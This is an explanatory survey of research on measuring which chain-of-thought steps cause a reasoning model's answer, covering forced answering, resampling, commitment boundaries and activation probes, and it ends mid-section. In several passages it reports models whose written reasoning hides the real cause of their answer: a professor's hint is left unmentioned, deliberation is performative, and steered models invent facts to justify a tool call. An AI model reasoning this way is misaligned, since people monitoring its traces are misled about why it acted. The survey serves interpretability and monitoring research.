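# Finding the steps in a model's chain of thought that cause its answer

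## What does it mean for one reasoning step to cause the answer?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate work, called a chain of thought or trace, before it gives a final answer. Twenty traces collected for *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) on hard mathematics questions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a language model handles one at a time. Much of this text makes no difference to the answer, but a single sentence may change it. Finding the sentences that cause the answer means asking what the model would have answered if a step had been absent or different. This question can be interpreted in several ways, and the same sentence can matter a great deal under one interpretation and not at all under another.

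### How a trace comes about

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A few thousand rounds produce a reasoning trace with an answer at the end.

The model's output therefore becomes its input. When it writes its fortieth sentence, it can use a number from its third, just as it can use the numbers in the question, and this is what allows an early step to affect the answer. The software also draws each token at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. At zero it always takes the most probable token, and higher values make less probable tokens more likely to be chosen. Bogdan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and chose questions that their model got right between 25% and 75% of the time. At such settings, asking the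 same question twice produces two different traces and sometimes two different answers. For questions like these, "the model's answer" is a set of probabilities, one for each answer it might reach.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, conclude that a single trace is too little evidence for a causal claim, because it is one draw from a distribution of possible traces. Nobody can write that distribution down in full, but anyone with access to the model can sample from it, starting at any point. The question plus all steps up to a chosen point is a prefix. One complete continuation from a prefix through to a final answer is a rollout. A researcher who samples 100 rollouts from the same prefix and counts the answers has an estimate of where the model stood at that point. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, write the prefix before step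 $t$ as

$$s_t = x \circ a_1 \circ \dots \circ a_{t-1},$$

where $x$ is the question, each $a_i$ is a step and $\circ$ joins texts end to end.

Language models are unusually convenient for causal experiments because researchers can return them to the same state as often as they like, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. A model's state depends only on the text so far and its fixed weights, so rerunning it from the same prefix restores that state.

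### Where one step ends and the next begins

A small invented trace will serve for the rest of this discussion. The question is how many days after 3 March the 20th of June falls, and the model writes:

1. I'll count month by month.
2. March has 31 days, so 28 remain.
3. April adds 30 and May adds 31.
4. With 20 days of June, that makes 28 + 30 + 31 + 20 = 109.
5. Let me check this with day numbers.
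6. 3 March is day 62 of the year and 20 June is day 171, and 171 − 62 = 109.

The model then answers "109 days". The steps are numbered here for convenience. Real traces aren't numbered, so researchers have to decide what counts as one step. *TRACES* (2026) reviews the usual ways of splitting a trace into steps and finds no consensus.

Bogdan and colleagues split the chain of thought into sentences because they consider a sentence more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several steps. But *TRACES* points out that one step of mathematical reasoning often takes several sentences.

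Most other work splits the chain of thought into paragraphs at double line breaks. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) traces support for this practice to PRM800K, a dataset of solutions with newline-separated steps, where large-scale human annotation suggested that such breaks often separate subgoals. The same paper notes that there are still few direct tests of the method. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports one, in which each paragraph was labelled by the kind of mental process it expresses and 82.2% received exactly one label. Splitting at sentences instead produced about 1.63 times as many units and left the main patterns broadly unchanged. These results are decent support for using paragraphs by default, but a high importance score for one of the remaining 17.8% may not show which part of the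 paragraph matters. The method also fails when a blank line falls in the middle of a code snippet, a derivation or a list of cases, or when a model rarely uses blank lines, as *Reasoning Jury* (2026) notes.

Another approach is to split the trace at words that a model tends to use when starting a new step, such as "Now". *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares a rule of this kind with the cuts that another language model made on 545 traces. 91.5% of the pieces matched, and nearly all the errors were pieces that should have been split further. The rule takes little compute, but each model needs its own word list, and nobody checked the rule on coding tasks. One can also ask a language model to do all the cutting, or prompt the reasoning model to mark its own steps as it writes, though that prompt changes the text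 being studied.

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) let the user choose the "units". These can be any segments, including sentences of the question, so the user can compare how much a condition in the question and a thought in the trace each contribute to the answer, on the same scale. Two studies that use different units are therefore not ranking the same things.

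The choice of unit also affects the scores. If one calculation spans three sentences, each sentence may look unimportant because the model can reconstruct it from the other two, while the paragraph containing all three looks important. Smaller units also require more experiments. Du and colleagues, who split traces at double line breaks, counted hundreds of steps per trace and sometimes over a thousand in a small model with its reasoning mode switched on.

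### Setting a step by hand

Traces containing the word "Wait" might end in wrong answers more often than others even if the word does no harm, since hard questions could produce both the hesitation and the errors. To distinguish causation from correlation, a researcher intervenes on the step, leaves everything before it unchanged, and looks at what changes afterward. She may delete the step, replace it with a sentence of different meaning, or corrupt a number in it. She may also leave the text as it is and stop the model from attending to the step when it processes later tokens. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, instead adjust the model's weights to make it less likely to write the step.

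Some signals take less compute and require no intervention, such as how much attention a step receives or how uncertain the model was while writing it. Li and colleagues object that these signals describe the model's behavior at the step but don't show whether the answer depends on it. Removing a step with a low score could still change the answer.

An intervention always compares the original step with whatever replaces it, so the result depends on the replacement. If we change "28 remain" to "27 remain" in the example and let the model continue, it will probably add up to 108, at least until it checks. If we delete the sentence instead, the model will probably work out the 28 again. The step looks decisive only in the first experiment, but both results are valid, because the model uses the number when it is there and doesn't need the step to get it.

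### The questions inside "does this step matter?"

The total effect of a step is everything that changes when the step changes, including changes that occur because the model then writes different later steps. Its direct effect is what remains when the later text stays fixed. If we delete step 2 but keep steps 3 to 6, the model can still read "28 + 30 + 31 + 20 = 109" and will answer 109, so the direct effect of step 2 on the answer is close to zero. The total effect of a wrong number in step 2 can still be large, because the error can carry into step 4. Li and colleagues raise this problem with deletion tests, since the steps left in place may carry the information that the deleted step supplied. In *Thought Anchors*, sampling new rollouts measures the total effect of a sentence, and blocking attention to it is an attempt to isolate the direct effect. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applies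 the same distinction to the whole trace. It treats the reasoning as a mediator and separates the question's direct influence on the answer from the influence that passes through the reasoning.

Necessity and sufficiency divide the problem along another line. A step is necessary if the answer is lost without it, and sufficient if it yields the answer with little other support. Both come in degrees. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) gives the standard definitions. The probability of necessity concerns cases in which cause and effect both occurred, and is the chance that the effect would have failed had someone removed the cause. The probability of sufficiency concerns cases in which neither occurred, and is the chance that adding the cause would have brought the effect about. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought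 Reasoning*, carry this over to traces. They ask about sufficiency for the whole trace and about necessity for each step:

$$PN = P\big(A_{do(s_{<t},\ \bar{s}_t,\ s'_{>t})} \neq y \;\big|\; A = y,\ S,\ q\big).$$

Here $q$ is the question, $S$ the original trace, $A$ the model's answer and $y$ the correct one. *Do* marks an intervention in which we keep the steps before $t$, replace step $t$ with a corrupted version $\bar{s}_t$, and let the model write new later steps $s'_{>t}$. The formula gives the probability that a correct answer turns into a wrong one.

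In the example, step 4 and step 6 each give 109 independently. Each is close to sufficient, so neither is necessary. A test that deletes one step at a time and keeps the rest would score both near zero, which might suggest that the model does not rely on its arithmetic. Bogdan and colleagues say their analysis does not fully handle this kind of overdetermination.

Du and colleagues describe a logically necessary step that doesn't make the right answer more likely. A strong model evaluates a true-or-false expression and would reach the right answer from any point in its trace. One step works out part of the expression, and a wrong value there could spoil the result. But the model was going to get that part right anyway, so writing the step down adds zero to the probability of a right answer. Du and colleagues regard the zero as correct. It accurately measures how much the step improved this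 model's chances, though it is a poor guide to the structure of the proof.

A step can also affect things other than the answer. Step 5, "Let me check this with day numbers", has no effect on the 109 but is why step 6 exists. Bogdan and colleagues measure such links by how much more often a later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appears in rollouts that contain the earlier one. Ranking steps only by their effect on the answer would put step 5 at the bottom, even though the same words might have led the model to correct its answer if the first count had been wrong.

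Finally, the question can be about this one trace or about all the traces the model might have written. Wei and colleagues distinguish the model's internals, the distribution of traces and the single given trace as levels of causal analysis, and they work on the last. They remove a unit from the existing text and measure how probable the later words remain. Sampling rollouts instead shows what else the model might have written. Step 1 of the example may well matter to the exact wording of steps 2 to 4 but not across rollouts, if the model nearly always gets to 109 by one method or another. Explaining why this trace reads as it does requires the single-trace result, while predicting the model's behavior next time requires the result across rollouts.

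### Putting a number on a change in the answers

Suppose that rollouts without a certain step end in answer A with probability 0.8 and answer B with probability 0.2, and that with the step the figures are 0.3 and 0.7. The usual measure of the distance between two such distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the possible answers $a$,

$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

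With $P$ for the answers without the step and $Q$ for those with it, the sum is

$$0.8 \ln \frac{0.8}{0.3} + 0.2 \ln \frac{0.2}{0.7} \approx 0.785 - 0.251 \approx 0.53.$$

The divergence is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and is never negative. The order of the distributions matters, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. The divergence of the second distribution from the first is about 0.58. The divergence also becomes infinite if some answer occurs without the step but has probability zero with it, which is a problem when the probabilities are estimated from a hundred rollouts.

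A simpler description of the same change is that the probability of B rose by 0.5. Unlike KL divergence, this signed difference shows whether the step made B more or less likely. If the labels A and B were swapped throughout, the divergence would still be 0.53, although the step would now make B less likely. Du and colleagues add that KL divergence can grow because of answers that nobody cares about. For example, if the correct answer stays at 0.5 while two wrong ones go from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.42 nats, even though the chance of being right has not changed. But KL divergence works for any number of possible answers, without anyone having to choose which one to measure. Macar and colleagues used it where a model could end in several kinds of action, and switched to the signed difference for a yes-or-no decision.

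### Moving the answer and reporting the reason

None of these measures shows whether a step is faithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) adopts an earlier definition of faithfulness as the alignment between an explanation and the model's true reasoning process. A step can have a large causal effect on the answer without being faithful in this sense. For example, if a multiple-choice question follows a statement that a professor favors B, the model may write several sentences about the subject that lean towards B, never mention the professor, and answer B. Those sentences can help cause the answer, and Zaman and Srivastava find cases in which they do. But the sentences omit why the model wrote them and not others, and researchers disagree about whether that omission makes the chain of thought unfaithful or merely incomplete.

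A step can also be faithful without contributing to the answer. A model that has already settled on B because of a professor's suggestion might write "I am going with B because the professor said so". The sentence would be true, but deleting it would not change the answer. So a causal score cannot replace a test of faithfulness, and passing such a test does not show that a step contributed to the answer.

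### What people want the rankings for

To debug a trace, we need to find the sentence where it went wrong, and the natural thing to measure is a sentence's total effect on the answer. To shorten a trace, we need to know which steps can be removed. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes small subsets of steps that suffice for the correct answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces by up to 55%, with little loss of performance, by stopping once the answer had become stable. Step scores can also guide training. Li and colleagues used their step scores to reward useful steps over redundant ones and got responses up to 62% shorter on average. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, trained models on only the beginnings and ends of traces,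 without scoring single steps. These models did slightly better on average than models trained on complete traces.

The most demanding use of a trace is as evidence of why a model did what it did. A trace is good evidence only if its steps both affect the outcome and report the real reason for it, and fluent, sensible prose establishes neither. Du and colleagues caution against assuming that a model is understood because its trace is easy to read.

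## When does the model settle on its answer, and do later steps matter?

To find out when a model settles on its answer, researchers use forced answering, which some papers call early answering. They cut a finished trace after a chosen step, add the marker that model uses to end its reasoning, and append the opening of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is", for the model to complete. Doing this after every step, and once with no reasoning, shows what the model would have answered at each point. A trace of $n$ steps needs $n + 1$ very short runs, which takes much less compute than letting the model finish its reasoning from every step.

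In the date example, a model that has to answer after step 2 has only the 28 days of March written down, and must work out or guess the rest without writing anything more. After step 4, the text contains "109", and the model will almost certainly repeat it. The forced answer stays at 109 through steps 5 and 6, so those two steps probably don't affect the answer in this trace. Researchers disagree about how often later steps have no effect in other traces.

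### Four tests from 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used forced answering to look for post-hoc reasoning, which is text a model produces after its conclusion is already guaranteed. They sampled 100 traces for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks, using a 175-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to be a helpful assistant. The traces were short, averaging four sentences. After each sentence, they forced the model to answer and checked whether that answer matched the one from the complete trace.

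We can score a whole task by plotting the share of matches against the fraction of the trace that the model sees, then measuring the area above the curve. The score is zero if the model gives the same answer however little it sees, and it grows as the answer depends on more of the reasoning. The second column below gives this score.

| Task | Score when the trace is cut | Score when a mistake is added | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) |
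|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic exam questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions, 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
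| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on the bottom three tasks. As the last column shows, the model did not consistently rely on its reasoning most where reasoning helped most. LogiQA has the second-highest score but almost no gain in accuracy. On HellaSwag, reasoning changed some of the model's answers and lowered its accuracy, so a step that affects the answer can make it worse.

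For the third column, a second model rewrote one sentence of the trace to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. In one example, the question says that 24% of television owners have at least four sets, and the altered trace says 20%. The model carried the error through to 6%, which was not among the options, and then chose 4.67%, which was wrong. These scores are higher in every row, which may be because a planted error can lead the model to a different answer, while cutting the trace only removes reasoning that could have helped. Lanham and colleagues judged that at least 80% of the planted sentences were plausible mistakes, but the rest may not have been, so the scores may still be slightly too low.

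The other two tests address rival explanations of why reasoning helps. One explanation is that the extra tokens give the model more room to compute, regardless of their content. Lanham and colleagues replaced the trace with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest trace for that question, and found no gain in accuracy over answering immediately. The other explanation is that the wording carries information that human readers miss. To test this, they had a model that could not see the question paraphrase the opening sentences of the trace, then let the original model continue from the paraphrase. Accuracy stayed almost the same. So in the tasks where reasoning improved this model's accuracy, the improvement came from the content of the sentences.

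They also tested models of different sizes, comparing only each model's answers with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, the answer changed less often as models grew and as sums got easier, since a model that can already do a sum has less need for reasoning.

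*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) still uses all four tests, to ask whether models rely more on their reasoning in languages with fewer resources. Zaman and Srivastava replace the whole trace with a single "..." because they found that repeated filler gives less reliable measurements. They also classify individual traces by whether the answer changes, whereas the original test compared accuracies. The bigger change is that reasoning models write much longer traces. Cutting a four-sentence trace in the middle leaves only two sentences, but with a longer trace researchers can ask exactly which sentence changed the answer.

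### Crediting a sentence with a change in the forced answer

Bogdan and colleagues turned forced answering into a score for single sentences. They forced an answer 100 times at every sentence boundary, which gives a distribution of answers before sentence $i$ and another after it. The forced-answer importance of the sentence is the KL divergence between the two:

$$D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{forced}}(A \mid s_i) \parallel P_{\text{forced}}(A \mid s_{i+1})\big),$$

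where $s_i$ is the prefix that ends just before sentence $i$ and $s_{i+1}$ the prefix that includes it. Sentences that carry out a calculation scored highest, as one would expect of a measure that rewards getting the answer onto the page.

Bogdan and colleagues point out a flaw in this measure. Suppose forced answers in the date example are right 10% of the time after each of steps 1 to 3, and 95% of the time after step 4. The measure then gives step 4 nearly all the credit. But suppose also that after writing step 1, "I'll count month by month", the model goes on to write something like step 4 in 98 out of 100 rollouts, while a model that starts differently often picks a method that goes wrong. In that case, step 1 made the right answer likely, and step 4 was almost certain to follow. Forced answering can't detect this because it stops the model before step 1 can affect later steps. Bogdan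 and colleagues propose an alternative, counterfactual importance, which lets the model finish its reasoning each time.

The two measures capture different things. Forced answering finds where the answer becomes available, which is arguably the right way to determine when a model settles, but it is a poor guide to what led the model to that answer.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues used forced answering to look for a single sentence at which the model settles. They tested three open models: gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI, Qwen3-14B from Alibaba and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it from Google. The questions came from MATH-500 (500 competition problems), AIME 2025 (harder and more recent ones), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles that need many deductions) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science with multiple-choice answers). After each sentence they forced an answer and recorded how confident the model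 was in it. Writing $X_i$ for the question, the first $i$ sentences and the text that forces an answer, the step confidence is

$$p_i = \max_a P(a \mid X_i),$$

the probability of the likeliest first token of an answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

$$i^* = \underset{1 \le i \le n}{\arg\max}\,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

The large rise and the stable answer after it are empirical findings, since the formula requires neither. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, confidence was mostly either near its level without any reasoning or near its final level. The largest rise in a trace was a median of 4.6 times the second largest, across 3,119 traces from that model. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final levels in every trace analyzed.

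It is unclear which answer $p_i$ refers to. The paper's appendix describes it as the probability of the first token of the *final* answer, not of the likeliest answer at that point. The difference matters when a model becomes very sure of a wrong answer along the way, because the formula above could then put the boundary at the wrong sentence. At least for gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, Scalena and colleagues found that the prefix up to the boundary gave the final answer in every trace they kept for this test.

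When the answer settles depends mostly on the model. Across datasets, Gemma often reached its final answer after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

The sentences before the boundary appear to be real reasoning. In many traces, the model made one or more confident wrong guesses and then abandoned them. On MATH-500, such traces from gpt-oss-20b averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer. Separate traces for the same question also tended to include the same wrong guesses, which suggests that the guesses were not noise from the forcing procedure.

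Scalena and colleagues tested the two sides of the boundary by shifting randomly chosen numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 traces by between one and five. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, 61% of answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after it. When they altered 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%.

The gap is large, but the comparison is lopsided. The "before" condition removed everything after the boundary, so the model had nothing to recover from. The "after" condition kept the whole trace, including an intact first part that already supported the answer. A fairer test would keep the full text in both cases. With half of the later numbers wrong, 72% of answers stayed the same, but 28% changed even though the reasoning behind the original answers was still there to read. So the model does draw on the later text when it answers,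 which fits poorly with the paper's description of these steps as *epiphenomenal* (accompanying a process without affecting it). The test supports only the claim that the later text, left as the model wrote it, seldom changes the answer.

### The traces left out

Scalena and colleagues excluded traces in which the model already answered correctly without reasoning, and those in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. They also excluded traces in which an intermediate answer differed from the final one but began with the same token. In those traces, a model whose intermediate answer is 420 can appear to have already settled on a final answer of 49. This overlap affected about 9% of traces on average, but 57% of Gemma's on AIME 2025.

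The rules are sensible, but together they shape the result. The first removes the easiest questions, where the model might settle on its answer before the trace begins. The second keeps only traces in which confidence rises substantially. It doesn't require the rise to happen in one sentence, so that remains a finding, but we can't say how common such one-sentence rises are among all traces. The second rule should also remove most traces that end in a wrong answer, since they rarely show high final confidence in the correct one. This includes traces where the model had the right answer and then abandoned it. The finding that later sentences change little therefore applies mainly to traces in which reasoning succeeded.

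### Stopping at the boundary

Forcing an answer after every sentence is too slow for everyday use, so Scalena and colleagues trained probes to find the boundary while the model writes. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations at the end of recent sentences and labels the current sentence as having no guess, a passing guess or the final guess. They trained the probes on MATH-500 traces and tested them on other MATH-500 questions and the other three datasets.

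The probes usually fired at the boundary or somewhat after it. On MATH-500, they did so in 98% of traces for Qwen3, 92% for gpt-oss-20b and 62% for Gemma, where they missed the boundary entirely a quarter of the time. They fired at the exact sentence much less often, between 4% and 27% of the time. A small delay does no harm when the goal is to save tokens, but for attribution it means that this kind of probe locates a region of the trace, not a specific sentence.

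On MATH-500, stopping gpt-oss-20b at the probe's first report of a final guess saved 39% of reasoning tokens and kept 89% of the model's full accuracy. Waiting for five such reports in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. Cutting every trace at a fixed fraction of its length did worse throughout. The 55% saving in the paper's abstract is the best case across models and datasets, and the conclusion gives 35%. On ZebraLogic, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% for a saving of only 6%. The most likely reason is that the probe sometimes fired before the reasoning that mattered.

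### Recall questions and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked how far the written trace lags behind what the model could already answer. They studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, and compared three ways of predicting the final answer from part of a trace: forced answering, a probe that pools activations across all the text so far, and a text monitor. The monitor was a separate language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that read the partial trace and predicted the model's answer, or declined if the text didn't indicate one.

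The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers on MMLU questions 88% of the time when it pooled activations across many tokens, but only 32% of the time when it read a single token's activations, slightly above the 25% expected by chance with four options. When the pooling probe was trained on random labels, its accuracy fell to 28%, which suggests that it was reading information from the activations rather than solving the questions itself.

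On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up much later. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, because the model keeps writing text that reads as deliberation but doesn't show that the model is already confident. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved together. They quantified this contrast by comparing how fast the monitor's accuracy rises over a trace with how fast the accuracy of each of the other two methods rises, where zero means the rates are equal.

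| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Some of the lag comes from the monitor's instructions, which were to decline when in doubt. A monitor that declined less often would have lagged less. But the instructions were the same for both sets of questions, so they can't easily explain why the lag nearly disappears for DeepSeek-R1 on the hard set.

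Two traces from DeepSeek-R1 illustrate these numbers. In one, the model was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. It wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe gave over 90% to the same option throughout. In the other, which involved a question about a print statement in Python 3, the probe first favored the answer that is correct for Python 2. At step 38 the model began discussing the difference between the versions, and the text and the probe changed together.

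Among versions of DeepSeek-R1 from 1.5 billion parameters upward, probes could read the answer at the start of an MMLU trace more accurately in the larger models, which fits the pattern Lanham and colleagues found. Forced answering was less accurate than the probes in these models, and in the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters its accuracy fell during the second half of the trace. Boppana and colleagues suspect that ending the reasoning abruptly puts a model in a situation it would not have produced itself. If so, a forced answer can be wrong because of the interruption, even when the model has already settled on its answer.

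### Does rechecking change anything?

The two studies seem to conflict over sentences like "Wait, let me reconsider". Boppana and colleagues had a language model mark three kinds of turning point in each trace: backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more from start to finish. These traces had 0.020 turning points per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096. Boppana and colleagues conclude that turning points mostly reflect genuine uncertainty.

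Turning points are more common in traces with large shifts in belief, but the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" alongside such shifts is too strong. Traces that were confident throughout still contained turning points at about half the usual rate. When Boppana and colleagues looked for shifts in the probe within ten steps of a turning point, they found no consistent pattern. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift, but this pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, changed again for GPT-OSS, and depended on the size of the window. So a trace with much backtracking is more likely to be one in which the model's answer was unsettled, but any particular "wait" is weak evidence of a shift near that step.

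Scalena and colleagues reach a similar view of the individual "wait". They found that sentences opening with words such as "wait", "but" or "check" were about as common after the boundary as before it, and that those after the boundary did not change the forced answer. This is compatible with the earlier result, which compares whole traces rather than positions within a trace. A model may recheck more when the answer to a question is uncertain and keep rechecking after the uncertainty is gone.

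The disagreement about difficulty is more substantial. Boppana and colleagues find that how much of a trace is performative depends on the kind of question, while Scalena and colleagues find that the model family matters more. The filters probably explain much of this disagreement. Boppana and colleagues see their strongest effect on questions that the model can answer at once, and Scalena and colleagues discarded exactly those questions, which makes an effect of difficulty harder to detect. The *Reasoning Theater* results are also consistent with differences between models, since GPT-OSS scored 0.227 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.012 on the same GPQA-Diamond questions. Both factors seem to matter, and which looks larger depends on the range of questions and models in a study.

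### Decisions before the first word

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model, given a request and a list of software tools, calls a tool or replies without one. They used a linear probe to predict this choice from the activations of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B just before the first reasoning token. The probe's score is how often it ranks a random case that ends in a tool call above a random case that doesn't, so chance is 50%. It scored above 90% for both models on both benchmarks, and above 95% in three of the four model-benchmark combinations.

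About 5% of the way into the trace, the probe's prediction score then dropped, but it recovered to nearly 100% by the end. The decision the probe read before the reasoning matched the one it read at the end more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, up to one in five, the reading changed while the model reasoned.

To test whether the early signal helps cause the decision, Esakkiraja and colleagues used steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations as it runs. Their vector was the average activation in cases that ended in a tool call minus the average in cases that didn't. They added it to push the model toward a call and subtracted it to push the model away. At the strongest setting, on 100 test cases in each direction, this flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, with both extremes coming from GLM-Z1-9B on different benchmarks. A vector from an unrelated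 true-or-false task flipped no decisions.

The reasoning traces changed to fit the direction of steering. In one case, a user asked for a song, but the only tool could set the volume. Unsteered, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music. When steered toward a tool call, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Two other language models compared steered and unsteered responses. On one benchmark, both judges agreed on a label for 58 cases where steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. They labeled 53 of these as inventing facts or intentions to support the call. Steering also usually made the reasoning longer, sometimes twice as long, including in many cases where the decision didn't change.

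Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the steering vector from activations before the reasoning, but applied it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote, so it was present at every reasoning step. Their result therefore doesn't prove that the model decides first and that the reasoning has no effect. Qwen3-4B's decisions were also easier to flip with reasoning than without. On one benchmark, the strongest steering toward a call flipped 62% of decisions when the model reasoned first and 29% when it answered directly. If the reasoning had no effect, these rates should be the same. A natural interpretation is that steering changed the text slightly at each step, and the text then changed the decision.

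### Why a readable answer does not make later steps idle

If a probe can predict the final answer from the model's activations, then the activations contain information about that answer. The model may have already decided, but the prompt may also make the outcome predictable before it has. For example, when a user asks for a song and the model's only tool is a volume control, a probe can learn that the model makes no tool call when its tools don't fit the request. The probe would then predict correctly even if the model reached its decision only by working through the mismatch in its chain of thought.

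Forced answering provides stronger evidence because the model gives the answer from the prefix, which makes the prefix sufficient in the sense explained earlier. Later steps may still be able to change the answer, though. When a check passes, like step 6 in the date example, the forced answer stays the same whether or not the model would have revised it after a failed check.

Later steps sometimes change a correct answer to a wrong one. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) forced models to answer at every line break in their chain of thought, and looked for traces in which some prefix gave the correct answer but the complete trace ended wrong. This happened for Qwen3 and InternS1 on 20–22% of GPQA questions and 33% of AIME 2025 problems. If Qwen3 had always stopped at the first correct prefix, its accuracy on AIME 2025 would have been 91.7% instead of 58.3%.

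These figures overstate how often a model abandons an answer it had settled on. A prefix counts as correct even if the model was unsure, and a trace with more than a hundred prefixes gives the model many chances to guess correctly when there are only four options. Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should then inflate the rate most on multiple-choice questions, but in their tests on questions with images, the rate was 11% for multiple-choice questions and 24% for free-form ones. This answers part of the objection, but it doesn't show that the models were ever confident in the correct answers they later changed. Under the thresholds Scalena and colleagues use, the model would be counted as having made no guess in some of those cases.

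Their early-stopping test is more informative about steps that come after an answer appears stable. On the questions with images, they stopped the models after the forced answer stayed the same for five steps in a row. This cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9 and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Most of the discarded steps therefore didn't affect whether the answer was right, but on balance the models lost a few correct answers that further reasoning would have reached.

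## What happens if the model reasons again from that point?

Forced answering misses what a step contributes through later steps. To capture this, Bogdan and colleagues let the model go on reasoning. For each sentence of a finished trace, they compare 100 rollouts that start just after the sentence with 100 that start just before it, where the model has to write something new in its place. Every rollout runs to a final answer. If the two sets of answers differ, the sentence affected the answer, either directly or through later sentences.

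Each set of rollouts can serve in two comparisons. The rollouts that start just after sentence 5 also start just before sentence 6, so a trace needs 100 rollouts per sentence boundary rather than 200 per sentence. Working with sentences instead of tokens also keeps the number of starting points manageable. In a post adapted from the paper, Bogdan and Macar note that a trace usually has 10 to 30 times as many tokens as sentences.

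### Comparing the answers

Write $S_i$ for the sentence under test, $A_{S_i}$ for the final answer of a rollout that keeps it, and $A'_{S_i}$ for the final answer of a rollout that starts just before it. The resampling importance of the sentence is the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers:

$$\text{importance}_r(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[p(A'_{S_i}) \parallel p(A_{S_i})\big].$$

The replacement sentence is one the model might have written at that point, which isn't always true of planted mistakes like those Lanham and colleagues used.

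The infinite divergences mentioned earlier can arise at some of the steps that matter most. Suppose that without a certain sentence 60 of 100 rollouts end in the answer 19 and 40 end in 20, while with it all 100 end in 19. The usual remedy is smoothing, or adding a small number to every count before working out the probabilities. Adding 1 gives a divergence of 1.19 nats, while adding 0.1 gives 2.09. The formula doesn't specify how much to add, so two researchers with identical rollouts could report very different scores. The rise in accuracy is 40 percentage points and needs no smoothing. Bogdan and colleagues also plot accuracy because they find it more intuitive, but they use KL divergence for the analysis.

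### Leaving out replacements that repeat the original

When a model starts again from just before a sentence, it often writes nearly the same sentence. Take step 1 of the date example, "I'll count month by month". Suppose that rollouts with this step are right 90% of the time, that rollouts which begin with another method are right 40% of the time, and that the model opens 70 of 100 new rollouts with a version of the same plan. Those 70 give about 63 right answers and the other 30 give 12, so accuracy after resampling step 1 is 75%. If we treat all wrong answers as the same answer, the resampling importance is only 0.09 nats, although a different method would have lowered accuracy by 50 points.

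Bogdan and colleagues correct for this by keeping only the rollouts in which the replacement sentence, $T_i$, differs in meaning from the original. They call the result counterfactual importance:

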